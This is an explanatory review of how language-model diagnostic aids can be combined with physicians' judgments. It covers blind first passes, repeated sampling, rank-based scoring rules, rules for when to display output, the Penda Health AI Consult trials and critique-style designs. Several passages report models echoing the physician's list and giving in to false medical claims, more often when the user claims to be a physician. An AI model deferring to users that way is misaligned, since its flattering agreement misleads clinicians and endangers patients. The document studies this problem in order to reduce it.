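The simplest remedy is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's list, as in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial. The physician can still answer first, as long as the software withholds the list until the model has finished.

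*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* warns that echoing occurs even in workflows designed to keep the two analyses apart. But the workflow it tested gave the model the physician's list and the vignette together, with only an instruction to separate them. Withholding the list from the model would prevent it from echoing the list.

The physician's opinion can still reach the model through the record. If the notes on the man with the new knee say "likely pneumonia", the model reads that opinion on its first pass. Software could remove such assessments and send only the history, examination and test results, but it could not add a finding that the physician never looked for, such as the swollen calf.

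A blind first pass also protects only the first answer. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put false claims to five open models in 1.2 million trials based on 500 medical questions. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In these later challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the second counts only trials that began with a right answer. The questions also asked for medical facts rather than diagnoses. Even so, the results are reason enough to keep the model's first list on the screen while the conversation continues. If embolism disappears from a later answer, the physician can see that it was on the first list and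 ask what changed.

### Stated uncertainty and repeated sampling

When the model must see the physician's list, adding a sentence of doubt can make the model anchor on it less. The study of the 61 journal cases tested adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the list, telling the model that its user was inexperienced, and doing both. The models were GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

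Before these changes, the misleading list had cut how often GPT-5's lists included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each of the three approaches closed that gap, and none reduced the benefit of the expert's list. Stated uncertainty also restored the right diagnosis to Claude's and Gemini's lists, but did little to return it to first place for GPT-5 or Gemini. GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous next steps in at least some runs.

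Physicians who are wrong often don't know it, so a remedy that relied on them to report doubt would miss the worst cases. But the sentence did no measurable harm when the list was good, so software could add it to every list.

Another remedy is to run the model several times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across the 21 variants, this filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps echoed from 32% to 5%, and of severely harmful ones from 41% to 10%. It also removed about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps. These reductions overstate the filter's benefit, because the starting figures count a step that appeared in even one of 20 runs, and a physician who asks once would usually not see a step that rare. The filter also can't remove an error that the model repeats in most runs, and GPT-4o still kept eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps.

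### Combining independent answers by rule

Once the physician and the model have answered separately, someone has to combine their lists. Asking the model to do it exposes the model to the physician's opinion again, but a fixed rule does not. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a rule that gives each disease points according to its place on each list:

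score of a disease = sum over the lists of (weight of the list ÷ rank of the disease on it)

Sources that were more accurate on a separate set of cases get a larger weight. Suppose the physician, with a weight of 1, ranks pneumonia first, embolism second and heart failure third for the man with the new knee. The model, with a weight of 1.2, ranks embolism first, heart failure second and pneumonia third. Embolism scores 1/2 + 1.2 = 1.7 and pneumonia scores 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4, so embolism leads. If the model had read the physician's list and copied its order, pneumonia would have led embolism by 2.2 to 1.1.

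Zöller and colleagues applied the rule to 2,133 vignettes, with about 40,000 differentials from physicians and lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Combining one physician with one model was more accurate than using either alone, although most of the models outperformed the average physician. The physicians helped because their mistakes differed from the models'. Each model's list omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in about a third of those. When physician and model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong disease first, so the points for wrong answers were spread across different diseases, while the right diagnosis could get points from both lists. If the model echoed the physician, this benefit would be lost, because the physician's errors would also get points from both lists.

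These models date from 2023 and 2024. Adding a physician helped the best of them least, so the benefit may be even smaller for current models. The researchers also combined the lists after the fact and did not test what a physician would do after seeing a combined list.

A different rule brings in a second physician. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. With two possible answers and independent errors, this amounts to a majority vote of three. If each person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the rule gives the right answer 86% of the time. If the AI instead saw the first person's answer and echoed it half the time, the figure would drop to 81%, because the second person would never review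 the cases where the AI echoed an error.

Berger and colleagues simulated the rule using more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, four of them medical. It beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.5 points on average. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently agreed with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than advice, so its advantage depends on the AI usually being right.

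It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a busy emergency department may not have one to spare. Each of these tasks was a choice between two answers, such as whether or not a skin lesion was cancerous. With an open differential, the answers might be pneumonia from the first physician, embolism from the model and heart failure from the second physician, leaving no majority to follow.

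## Output shown by default or only on request

A model's answer can affect a diagnosis only if the physician sees it. Everett and colleagues ensured this by building the output into their procedure, but software used in a clinic needs a rule for when to show it.

### Three display rules

With default display, the designer chooses to show the model's output for every patient. The physician never misses a useful suggestion by not asking for it, but has to read or skip the output even for the many patients whose diagnosis was never in doubt. The physician also sees all of the model's mistakes. Electrocardiographs print their interpretations by default, and physicians in the Swedish study accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

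When output is shown only on request, the physician has to feel some doubt, decide that checking is worth the time, open the tool and read the answer. The tool takes none of the physician's attention for patients they don't ask about. But this design misses every error that the physician doesn't suspect, or suspects but is too busy to check.

With a trigger, the model runs on every case in the background, but the software shows the output only if a condition holds. For example, the model's leading diagnosis may differ from the physician's, or the record may suggest danger, as when a patient is breathless after an operation and no one has ordered a scan. The designer sets the threshold for showing the output. A high threshold lets errors through, while a low one leads to alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many alerts that they begin to ignore them all. A physician who gets no alert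 may also wrongly assume that the model agrees.

*How artificial intelligence can help us ‘Choose Wisely’* lists alert fatigue as one reason decision software usually changes physicians' behaviour only slightly or modestly. Most such software follows crude rules, such as advising against a lower-back scan because the physician did not tick a box for injury or cancer. An alert from a language model can draw on the patient's whole record, so it may be right more often, but it still interrupts the physician.

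### Do physicians know when they need help?

On-request display works best if physicians are unsure when they are wrong and sure when they are right. Charles Friedman and colleagues tested how well confidence matches correctness by giving difficult written cases to medical students, residents and fully trained internists. They measured confidence by asking participants to rate, after each diagnosis, how likely they would be to seek further help. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) reports that confidence matched correctness in 64% of the internists' cases and 63% of the residents'. Most of the mismatches were correct diagnoses that the physician doubted.

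These figures allow a rough estimate of how well on-request display could work. Out of 100 cases, the internists were confident in about 13 of their 50 wrong diagnoses and doubted about 23 of their 50 right ones. If they had asked for help whenever they felt they needed it, they would have asked in 74% of the cases they got wrong and 46% of those they got right. They would therefore have asked more often when they were wrong, but still left about a quarter of their errors unchecked.

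Friedman concluded that software should sometimes offer advice without waiting for the physician to ask. He also saw a risk in physicians asking too readily, because the advice may lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Other studies also suggest that physicians have some insight into their errors, but not enough. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents were clearly more confident in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones. But a researcher quoted in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* describes a study in which physicians got only about 5% of very difficult cases right and still rated their confidence at about 6 out of 10. Friedman's cases were also hard. Physicians may be less likely to suspect their errors when a case looks routine, as with the man with the new knee, who appears to have ordinary pneumonia.

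### Voluntary use of Isabel

Physicians may not ask for a system's suggestions even when they have doubts. Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, gave 80 junior doctors at four English children's units access to Isabel for five months. The doctors could consult it whenever they were unsure, but they had to enter the patient's details and their own diagnoses and plans before seeing its suggestions.

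The units saw 6,903 eligible children. The doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times (8.6%), entered a case 177 times (2.6%) and completed the procedure 125 times (1.8%). Kostopoulou and colleagues cite this trial's figure of around 2% when they argue against systems that wait for the physician to ask.

The figure is a poor measure of how often doctors wanted help. Only 226 of the 595 attempts got past the login, and doctors complained of missing passwords, slow connections and too few computers. At the unit with the most computers for its workload, they entered a case in 59 of 87 attempts, compared with 47 of 338 at another unit. Many also found it tedious to record their own decisions first, which the ordinary version of Isabel did not require. Requiring physicians to record a decision before seeing advice may therefore discourage voluntary use. Still, for more than nine in ten children, the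 doctors didn't try to open Isabel. The researchers reviewed only cases in which a doctor had used it, so nobody knows how many of the other assessments contained errors.

When the doctors did use Isabel, it seems to have helped. A panel of specialists reviewed 104 of the cases and judged a doctor's assessment unsafe if it left out a diagnosis the panel considered essential. The share of unsafe assessments fell from 45% to 33% after the doctors saw the suggestions. In another five cases, Isabel listed the missing diagnosis but the doctor passed over it. The doctors spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on the suggestions.

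The doctors also judged the usefulness of the advice poorly. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the improvement in their diagnoses (*r* = 0.28). Ramnarayan and colleagues had expected to recommend such software only for uncertain cases, but saw this correlation as a reason to consider using it for everyone.

### AI Consult: from a button to a traffic light

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried showing a language model's output on request and showing it when a trigger is met. Most of its patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, without a physician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinics' tool, AI Consult, changed.

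In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose what to get feedback on. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, far above the rate for Isabel, perhaps because the button was already in the record and they didn't have to retype the case. But Penda considered the rate too low, and clinicians often did not act on correct advice.

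The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a request. Whenever the clinician types in a key field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces a tick. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can leave their decision unchanged. The software therefore shows red output automatically and yellow output only on request, with the bell signalling that there is something to see.

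Small details of the rule made a large difference to how it worked:

- Penda first tried running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.
- Early versions showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited after each entry in case an alert was on its way.

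Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told them how they ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

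Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the first month, they found 6% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6% to 17%). In the following seven weeks, they found 16% fewer (7% to 24%), or about one error avoided for every 18 visits. They also found 13% fewer treatment errors.

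The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of raters also often disagreed about whether a diagnosis contained an error. The growth in the benefit after the first month was not measured by a randomised comparison, so it may reflect the coaching, the faster responses, the better thresholds or practice.

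A trigger can also miss errors. Raters found an error in 46% of diagnoses that ended on red, but also in 21% of those that ended on green, so clinicians could not safely take the green tick as confirmation. Visits were also longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

AI Consult critiques what the clinician has written, so these results reflect that design as well as the rule for when it shows its output. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

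### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

Another test of the second version began four days after that rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. This time there were no incentives to use AI Consult.

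Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to hospital care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and the result rules out a benefit that large but not a modest one.

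Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36). This supports the earlier finding on errors, though the experts again judged the written record. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may be avoidable.

The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. During the rollout, clinicians who saw the alerts learned to avoid triggering them, and the share of their visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Some of these clinicians were probably in the trial's control group and may have kept what they had learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

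The trial also shows that an on-screen alert may have little effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, so they must have found many of the partial responses inadequate.

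Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Output shown only on request would probably not have helped, because she would have had no reason to request it.

### Displayed but perhaps not read

Showing output by default does not ensure that the physician sees it. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covered 461 video visits at a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. An AI system that was not a language model questioned each patient by chat, then gave the physician a ranked list of diagnoses and suggested treatments, tests and referrals. Physicians had to scroll down to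 see this output, and nobody recorded who did.

Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final decisions as optimal in 67%. When the two differed in quality, reviewers rated the AI's higher about twice as often as the physicians'. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and some of them worked for the company that makes it, so the true gap may be smaller.

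The gap could mean that physicians read good advice and rejected it, or that they never saw it. A clinic would respond to the first problem by giving reasons for the advice and to the second by moving it up the page. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), Caroline Goldzweig, one of the researchers, said the study's major uncertainty was which of these had happened. A log of which physicians scrolled down would have reduced that uncertainty considerably.

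High agreement is just as hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time and the top diagnosis on the list 61% of the time. They could see the list, so they may have taken these diagnoses from it instead of reaching them independently. The review rightly treats the figures as measures of agreement, not accuracy.

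Physicians can also read correct advice and not believe it. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors with access to highly accurate AI advice still misjudged the patient's risk in 29% of cases. The AI gave no reasons for its advice, and doctors wanted an explanation when the advice differed from their own estimate.

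### When each rule is better

No published trial appears to have randomised physicians to see a language model's output by default or only on request. Korom and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians followed advice more often when software showed it automatically, but that is an improvement only if the advice is good. Penda switched from showing output when clinicians pressed a button to showing it automatically, but it did not randomise the switch, and it changed the prompts and coaching at the same time.

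The choice depends on how often the output corrects wrong diagnoses and spoils right ones, and on how often physicians request it in each case. Suppose physicians are wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and seeing the output corrects 50% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of right ones. Default display then corrects 10 diagnoses and spoils 4, a gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy. If the output is shown only on request, and physicians ask in 30% of the cases they have wrong and 10% of those they have right, they see it in 6 wrong cases and 8 right ones. It then corrects 3 diagnoses and spoils an average of 0.4, a gain of 2.6 points.

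If the misleading rate is 15%, default display still corrects 10 diagnoses but makes 12 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls by 2 points. On-request display corrects 3 and makes 1.2 wrong, so accuracy rises by 1.8 points. With these figures, default display is better only when the misleading rate is below about 10%.

The last column below shows what would happen if physicians asked as often as Friedman's internists said they would, in 74% of the cases they had diagnosed wrongly and 46% of those they had diagnosed correctly.

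| Misleading rate | Default display | On request, physicians seldom ask | On request, physicians ask whenever in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +6.0 | +2.6 | +5.6 |
| 15% | −2.0 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points, with a correction rate of 50%.*

If physicians consulted the model whenever they doubted their own diagnosis, they would gain nearly as much as under default display when the model seldom misleads them, and would avoid the loss from default display when it misleads them often. However, they would have to consult it in about half of all cases. In this example, physicians miss more of the benefit because they are reluctant to ask than because they are unaware of their errors, so making the tool quicker to open might achieve much of what default display does. The internists' cases were unusually hard, though, and physicians may doubt themselves less in everyday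 practice.

The example also assumes that physicians read everything the software displays. If they read only a fraction *r* of it, default display gains 6*r* points at the lower misleading rate. If *r* is below about 0.43, default display does worse than on-request display with physicians who seldom ask. Alert fatigue could therefore cancel the advantage of showing the output to everyone.

Physicians probably accept corrections and give up right answers at different rates depending on whether output is shown by default or only on request. Those who ask are usually in doubt, so they may be more likely to do both. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, requiring people to press a button to see the advice was one of the designs that, taken together, reduced reliance on wrong advice. But in a trial in Lahore, a model's errors misled physicians even though they could choose whether to consult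 it.

A trigger based on disagreement would interrupt physicians less often without changing these results much. Suppose the model disagrees with the physician in 18 of the 20 wrong cases and 16 of the 80 right ones. The software would then interrupt in 34 cases instead of 100. But physicians seldom change a diagnosis that the model agrees with, so nearly all the corrections and losses happen in those 34 cases. At the higher misleading rate, accuracy would still fall by about 2 points. To do better, the trigger also has to hold back advice that is likely to be wrong. The Cedars-Sinai system attempts this by withholding most of its recommendations when it cannot determine whether the patient needs emergency care. This happened in 133 visits that Zeltzer and colleagues left out of their comparison.

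## When the model criticises the physician's list

AI Consult, the tool in Penda Health's clinics, comments on what the clinician has written instead of presenting its own differential. In critique designs like this, the clinician makes the diagnosis and the model looks for errors and omissions. But critiques take several forms, and some reveal the model's own answer almost as plainly as a ranked list would.

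### Five forms of critique

Suppose the physician treating the man with the new knee has written "pneumonia, heart failure, pulled chest muscle" and hasn't thought of pulmonary embolism. The model could respond in any of these ways:

| Form | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Judging each listed diagnosis | "Pneumonia is plausible. Heart failure is unlikely, because it rarely causes sharp pain on breathing in. A pulled muscle would not explain the fever." |
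| Naming an omission | "The list lacks pulmonary embolism, which is more common in the weeks after a knee replacement." |
| Setting out evidence without a recommendation | "Pneumonia. For: fever, breathlessness, pain on breathing in. Against: the notes mention no cough." |
| Arguing the opposite case | "Suppose this is not pneumonia. A clot in the lungs could cause the pain, the breathlessness and the slight fever, and he had an operation three weeks ago." |
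| Asking questions | "What in his recent history could explain the breathlessness? Have you examined his calves?" |

A model that judges only the listed diagnoses can reorder or shorten the list but not add to it. In this example, that could do harm because the model has dismissed both alternatives to pneumonia, so the physician may become more confident of pneumonia even though embolism is still missing from the list.

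A critique that names a disease missing from the physician's list points out the omission, but it is also advice. A physician who reads "pulmonary embolism" in a critique learns one of the model's candidate diagnoses and may anchor on it as on any other suggestion. If the model instead gives evidence for and against each disease, the physician still does the ranking, but the evidence covers only diseases that someone has already proposed.

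A model instructed to argue for a different diagnosis will do so whether or not the physician is wrong. If the physician suspects pneumonia, the model's argument against it is therefore not evidence in itself. Only the findings the model cites count, and the physician has to check that they are real and that they favour the other disease.

Questions usually reveal the least. "Have you examined his calves?" nearly gives the diagnosis to a physician who knows what a swollen calf can mean after an operation, but it helps other physicians little. But a question can prompt the physician to go back to the patient and check for a finding that nobody has recorded.

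Software can also comment on the case without mentioning a diagnosis. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes displays, or cues, that highlight a patient's unusual features or compare the risks of different treatment plans. The researchers chose a range of cues because clinicians in an earlier study had most wanted help with complex cases, where treatment priorities compete. They asked clinical fellows, who had just begun to make decisions on their own, to think aloud while using the cues.

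### Critics of the 1980s

*Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's plan for anaesthetising a patient. Miller objected that programs which imitate a physician's decisions end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". ATTENDING instead started from the physician's own plan and discussed its risks. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), which proposes a similar program for trauma care, explains that ATTENDING used rules about the dangers of each technique for patients with particular conditions. ATTENDING then wrote a commentary that approved some choices and suggested alternatives to others.

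ATTENDING dealt with treatment, but Miller later built ICON, which critiqued diagnoses. A radiologist entered the findings from a chest X-ray and proposed a diagnosis. Its critique covered how the findings related to that diagnosis and which further findings would help settle it.

ONCOCIN, which planned cancer treatment from established protocols, began as an ordinary adviser. Its users disliked having to justify themselves every time they overrode it, so its developers, including Langlotz and Shortliffe, built a critiquing version. The program still generated a plan, but did not show it until the physician had entered one. It then compared the two step by step, listed the significant differences and explained any that the physician asked about. Gertner thought this approach was too awkward and slow for emergencies.

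The critiquing version of ONCOCIN applied its protocols to the patient's details and only then compared the result with the physician's plan. Many language models used as critics lack this safeguard because they receive the case and the physician's list together.

Gertner gives several reasons why these researchers preferred critique to advice. Physicians had tended to reject software that was slow, intrusive or seemed to challenge their judgment. A critiquing program can show nothing unless it detects a significant problem, and it leaves the physician in charge. Medicine often allows more than one good approach, so a program built around a single plan will criticise acceptable alternatives. Gertner also worried that physicians might follow a program's plan too literally without evaluating it, which is a form of automation bias.

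Most of these reasons suggest that physicians would accept a critic, not that they would diagnose better. The argument that there can be several good approaches also fits treatment better than diagnosis. Two anaesthetics may both be safe for the same patient, but the man with the new knee either has a clot in his lungs or does not. The argument is more relevant to his next steps, since physicians could reasonably choose different tests.

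Some later evaluations checked the quality of the comments. Gertner describes HyperCritic, which reviewed the records of patients with high blood pressure. It missed problems raised by the eight physicians it was compared with, but its comments agreed well with theirs. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* tested a critic of diabetes treatment called DiscovErr, and two experts both judged 89% of its comments important. These results show that critics can make sensible comments in a narrow field with written guidelines, but not whether physicians made better decisions after reading the comments.

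### The combined view

Everett and colleagues cite the work on ATTENDING and ONCOCIN as a precedent for their system. That system's combined view is a table of candidate diagnoses. Each row shows whether the physician, the model or both proposed the diagnosis, with brief comments on the findings that support it and those that conflict with it. The system also points out where the physician and model agree or disagree, then invites the physician to discuss the case.

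For the man with the new knee, the table might attribute pneumonia to both the physician and the model, heart failure to the physician alone and embolism to the model alone. The physician would therefore get an assessment of the listed diagnoses and learn of one missing from the list. Because the table shows where each diagnosis came from, the physician can quickly see which diseases they had not considered.

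The label "both" is only useful if the two lists are independent. In the clinician-first group, the model had already read the physician's answers, so a row marked "both" might only mean that the model repeated one of them.

The trial can't show how much the critique helped, because physicians who answered first were then given the model's own ranked diagnoses and suggested next steps as well as its comments on their answers. If a physician added embolism at that point, the reason might have been the model's list, the comment in the table or a second look at the case. The rise in the group's average score includes all of these effects.

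The system failed to show the combined view in 10% of clinician-first cases, but those cases can't settle the question either. There were only about 15 of them, out of 146, and the physicians still saw the model's answer. The failures were also not random, so those cases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A better test would have every physician record a differential and then randomly assign each to only reread the case, read the model's list, read a critique of their own list, or read both. The model would finish its analysis before receiving the physician's answers. The group that only reread the case would show the effect of a second look, and comparing the list and critique groups would show which helps more. Researchers would need to report how often physicians in each group changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one and a right diagnosis to a wrong one, because a critique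 might mislead fewer physicians but also correct fewer errors.

The Penda studies come closer to testing critique, because their control groups saw no output from the model. But neither study compared AI Consult's comments with a list of diagnoses, and the comments included suggested actions as well as critique.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) argues that software should help people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer and defending it. He calls this "evaluative AI" and introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you propose, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

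He illustrates the design with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses, without indicating which of them is most likely. The physician selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen then shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The physician can look at the other diagnoses in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

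This differs slightly from criticising a physician's list, because the software narrows the choice before the physician proposes anything. Highlighting three diagnoses out of seven is partial advice, and it would mislead a physician if the correct diagnosis were not among the three.

Miller thinks software should support the way experts often reason, which is to form a few explanations quickly and then look for evidence to test them. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003) in which those who fixed on one explanation did badly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers settled on an explanation early and then looked for evidence against it. The result fits a design in which the physician commits to an answer and the model helps to test it. It does not show that a model's help would make the other trainees perform as well, because the best ones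 may have known more.

He also thinks that making people answer before they see a recommendation does not go far enough. In his terms, the adviser is still Bluster, who now waits before giving an opinion. The physician still receives arguments for one answer and little help in assessing any other.

One way to put numbers on evidence uses the likelihood ratio. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate a "weight of evidence" for each finding and each possible answer:

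weight = log (probability of the finding if the answer is right ÷ probability of the finding if it is wrong)

A finding's weight is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recent knee operation is 5 times as common in breathless patients with an embolism as in those without one, sharp pain on breathing in is 1.5 times as common, and fever is 0.6 times as common. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios give weights of +0.70, +0.18 and −0.22. They add up to about 0.65, which corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the physician initially put the chance of embolism at 10%, these findings would raise it to 33%.

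The display would show the individual weights and leave the conclusion to the physician, who could discount a finding. In an example from Le and colleagues, the model might give a large weight to dense hair on a skin image, which a clinician knows is irrelevant. However, adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it. Breathlessness and a low oxygen level, for instance, often have the same cause, so adding both weights would count much of the evidence twice.

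### Two tests with lay people

Le and colleagues tested this design on 302 people who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. The researchers chose houses so that the model was right on six and wrong on six.

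| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

*Group averages, from Le and colleagues.*

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what turned out to be true, so it penalises confident mistakes most heavily. People who saw evidence for all three prices had significantly better scores than both other groups and took no longer. They followed the model less often, whether it was right or wrong.

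Whether that is a good trade depends on the model's accuracy. Seeing evidence for all three prices, instead of a prediction, cost about 6.6 points of agreement when the model was right and avoided 20.6 points of agreement when it was wrong. Suppose, generously, that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price. If the model is right a fraction *p* of the time, the net gain in accuracy is then

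20.6(1 − *p*) − 6.6*p*

percentage points, which is positive only when *p* is below about 0.76. In the experiment *p* was 0.5, which favours any design that makes people rely on the model less. By this rough rule, withholding the recommendation might help with a system like PULSE, whose main diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. It would do harm with one as accurate as Claude was on the rare bone diseases, where it was right for 36 of 40. House prices are a long way from medicine, though, and people might respond differently to a model that they knew was usually right.

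Hiding the prediction didn't stop the evidence from misleading people. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. The price was high, but every participant chose medium. A physician who read only the model's arguments for pneumonia could be misled in the same way without seeing a recommendation.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income, with up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. One group had no AI, and the others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both together, or evidence that appeared only when they pressed a button. The button version was meant to be closest to Miller's proposal, because it let people choose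 what to examine. It did not significantly improve their estimates, and participants made little use of the evidence.

The two experiments differed in several ways, so they don't directly contradict each other. Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz made the evaluative group ask for it. As with Isabel, a feature that people have to open may have little effect because they seldom open it. The tasks and incentives also differed, and people made only four estimates in Kornowicz's experiment.

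Neither experiment involved physicians, who know far more about disease than most people know about house prices. Physicians might use the evidence better, or dismiss whatever disagrees with their first impression. Miller warns that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He also expects his design to demand more mental effort, and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. It would therefore suit a puzzling case on a ward better than one in a crowded emergency department.

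How a model presents its reasons can also matter when it does give an answer. In a randomised experiment reported in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists improved most when the model explained its reasoning step by step. When it presented a differential diagnosis instead, they were at greater risk of following wrong advice. This suggests that a model that gives its answer with clear reasoning might still achieve some of what evaluative AI aims for.

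### Questions and learning

The case for asking questions comes partly from medical teaching. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, who randomised 496 fourth-year medical students in China and analysed data from 389 of them. Some students used an AI that gave answers on request, some used one that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and others had no AI.

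A week after losing access to the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case unaided. Of those who had started with only the reasoning prompts, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. Bihorac had expected questions to teach better than answers, but was struck that students left alone with hard cases learned no more than those given the answers.

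The result is promising but uncertain. More than a fifth of the randomised students are missing from the analysis, and a single case is a narrow test of skill. Bihorac does not give the group sizes. If the 389 students were divided equally among these three groups, the 95% interval for the difference between prompts and answers would run from about 1 to 20 percentage points. If the groups had fewer than about 120 students each, the interval would include zero.

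The students took the test without AI, so even if the effect is real, it concerns what they learned, not how well people diagnose with help. While the tools were still available, students who could request answers may have diagnosed more cases correctly than those who received only questions. A medical school might accept fewer correct diagnoses during training if students became better doctors as a result, but an emergency department has to diagnose its current patients correctly.

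Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss a study using test-like cases in which learners did not benefit from model output, even after experts had verified it. They link this to evidence that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge. For students, Bihorac would choose a tutor that lets them work through the case and then asks about a finding they overlooked.

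Learning also matters to practising physicians, who need to maintain their skills. But a hospital that adopts a questioning model for this reason should measure both what its physicians learn and how many diagnoses they miss while the model withholds its answer.

### How a critic can fail

A model has to read the physician's list to criticise it, so it may echo the list, and the echo can be harder to notice in a critique than in a differential. The physician can see how closely the model's own differential resembles theirs, but a comment such as "pneumonia is plausible" doesn't show whether the model would have included pneumonia without seeing it on the list. A blind first pass would help here too, if the software based the critique on the differences between the two answers, as ONCOCIN did.

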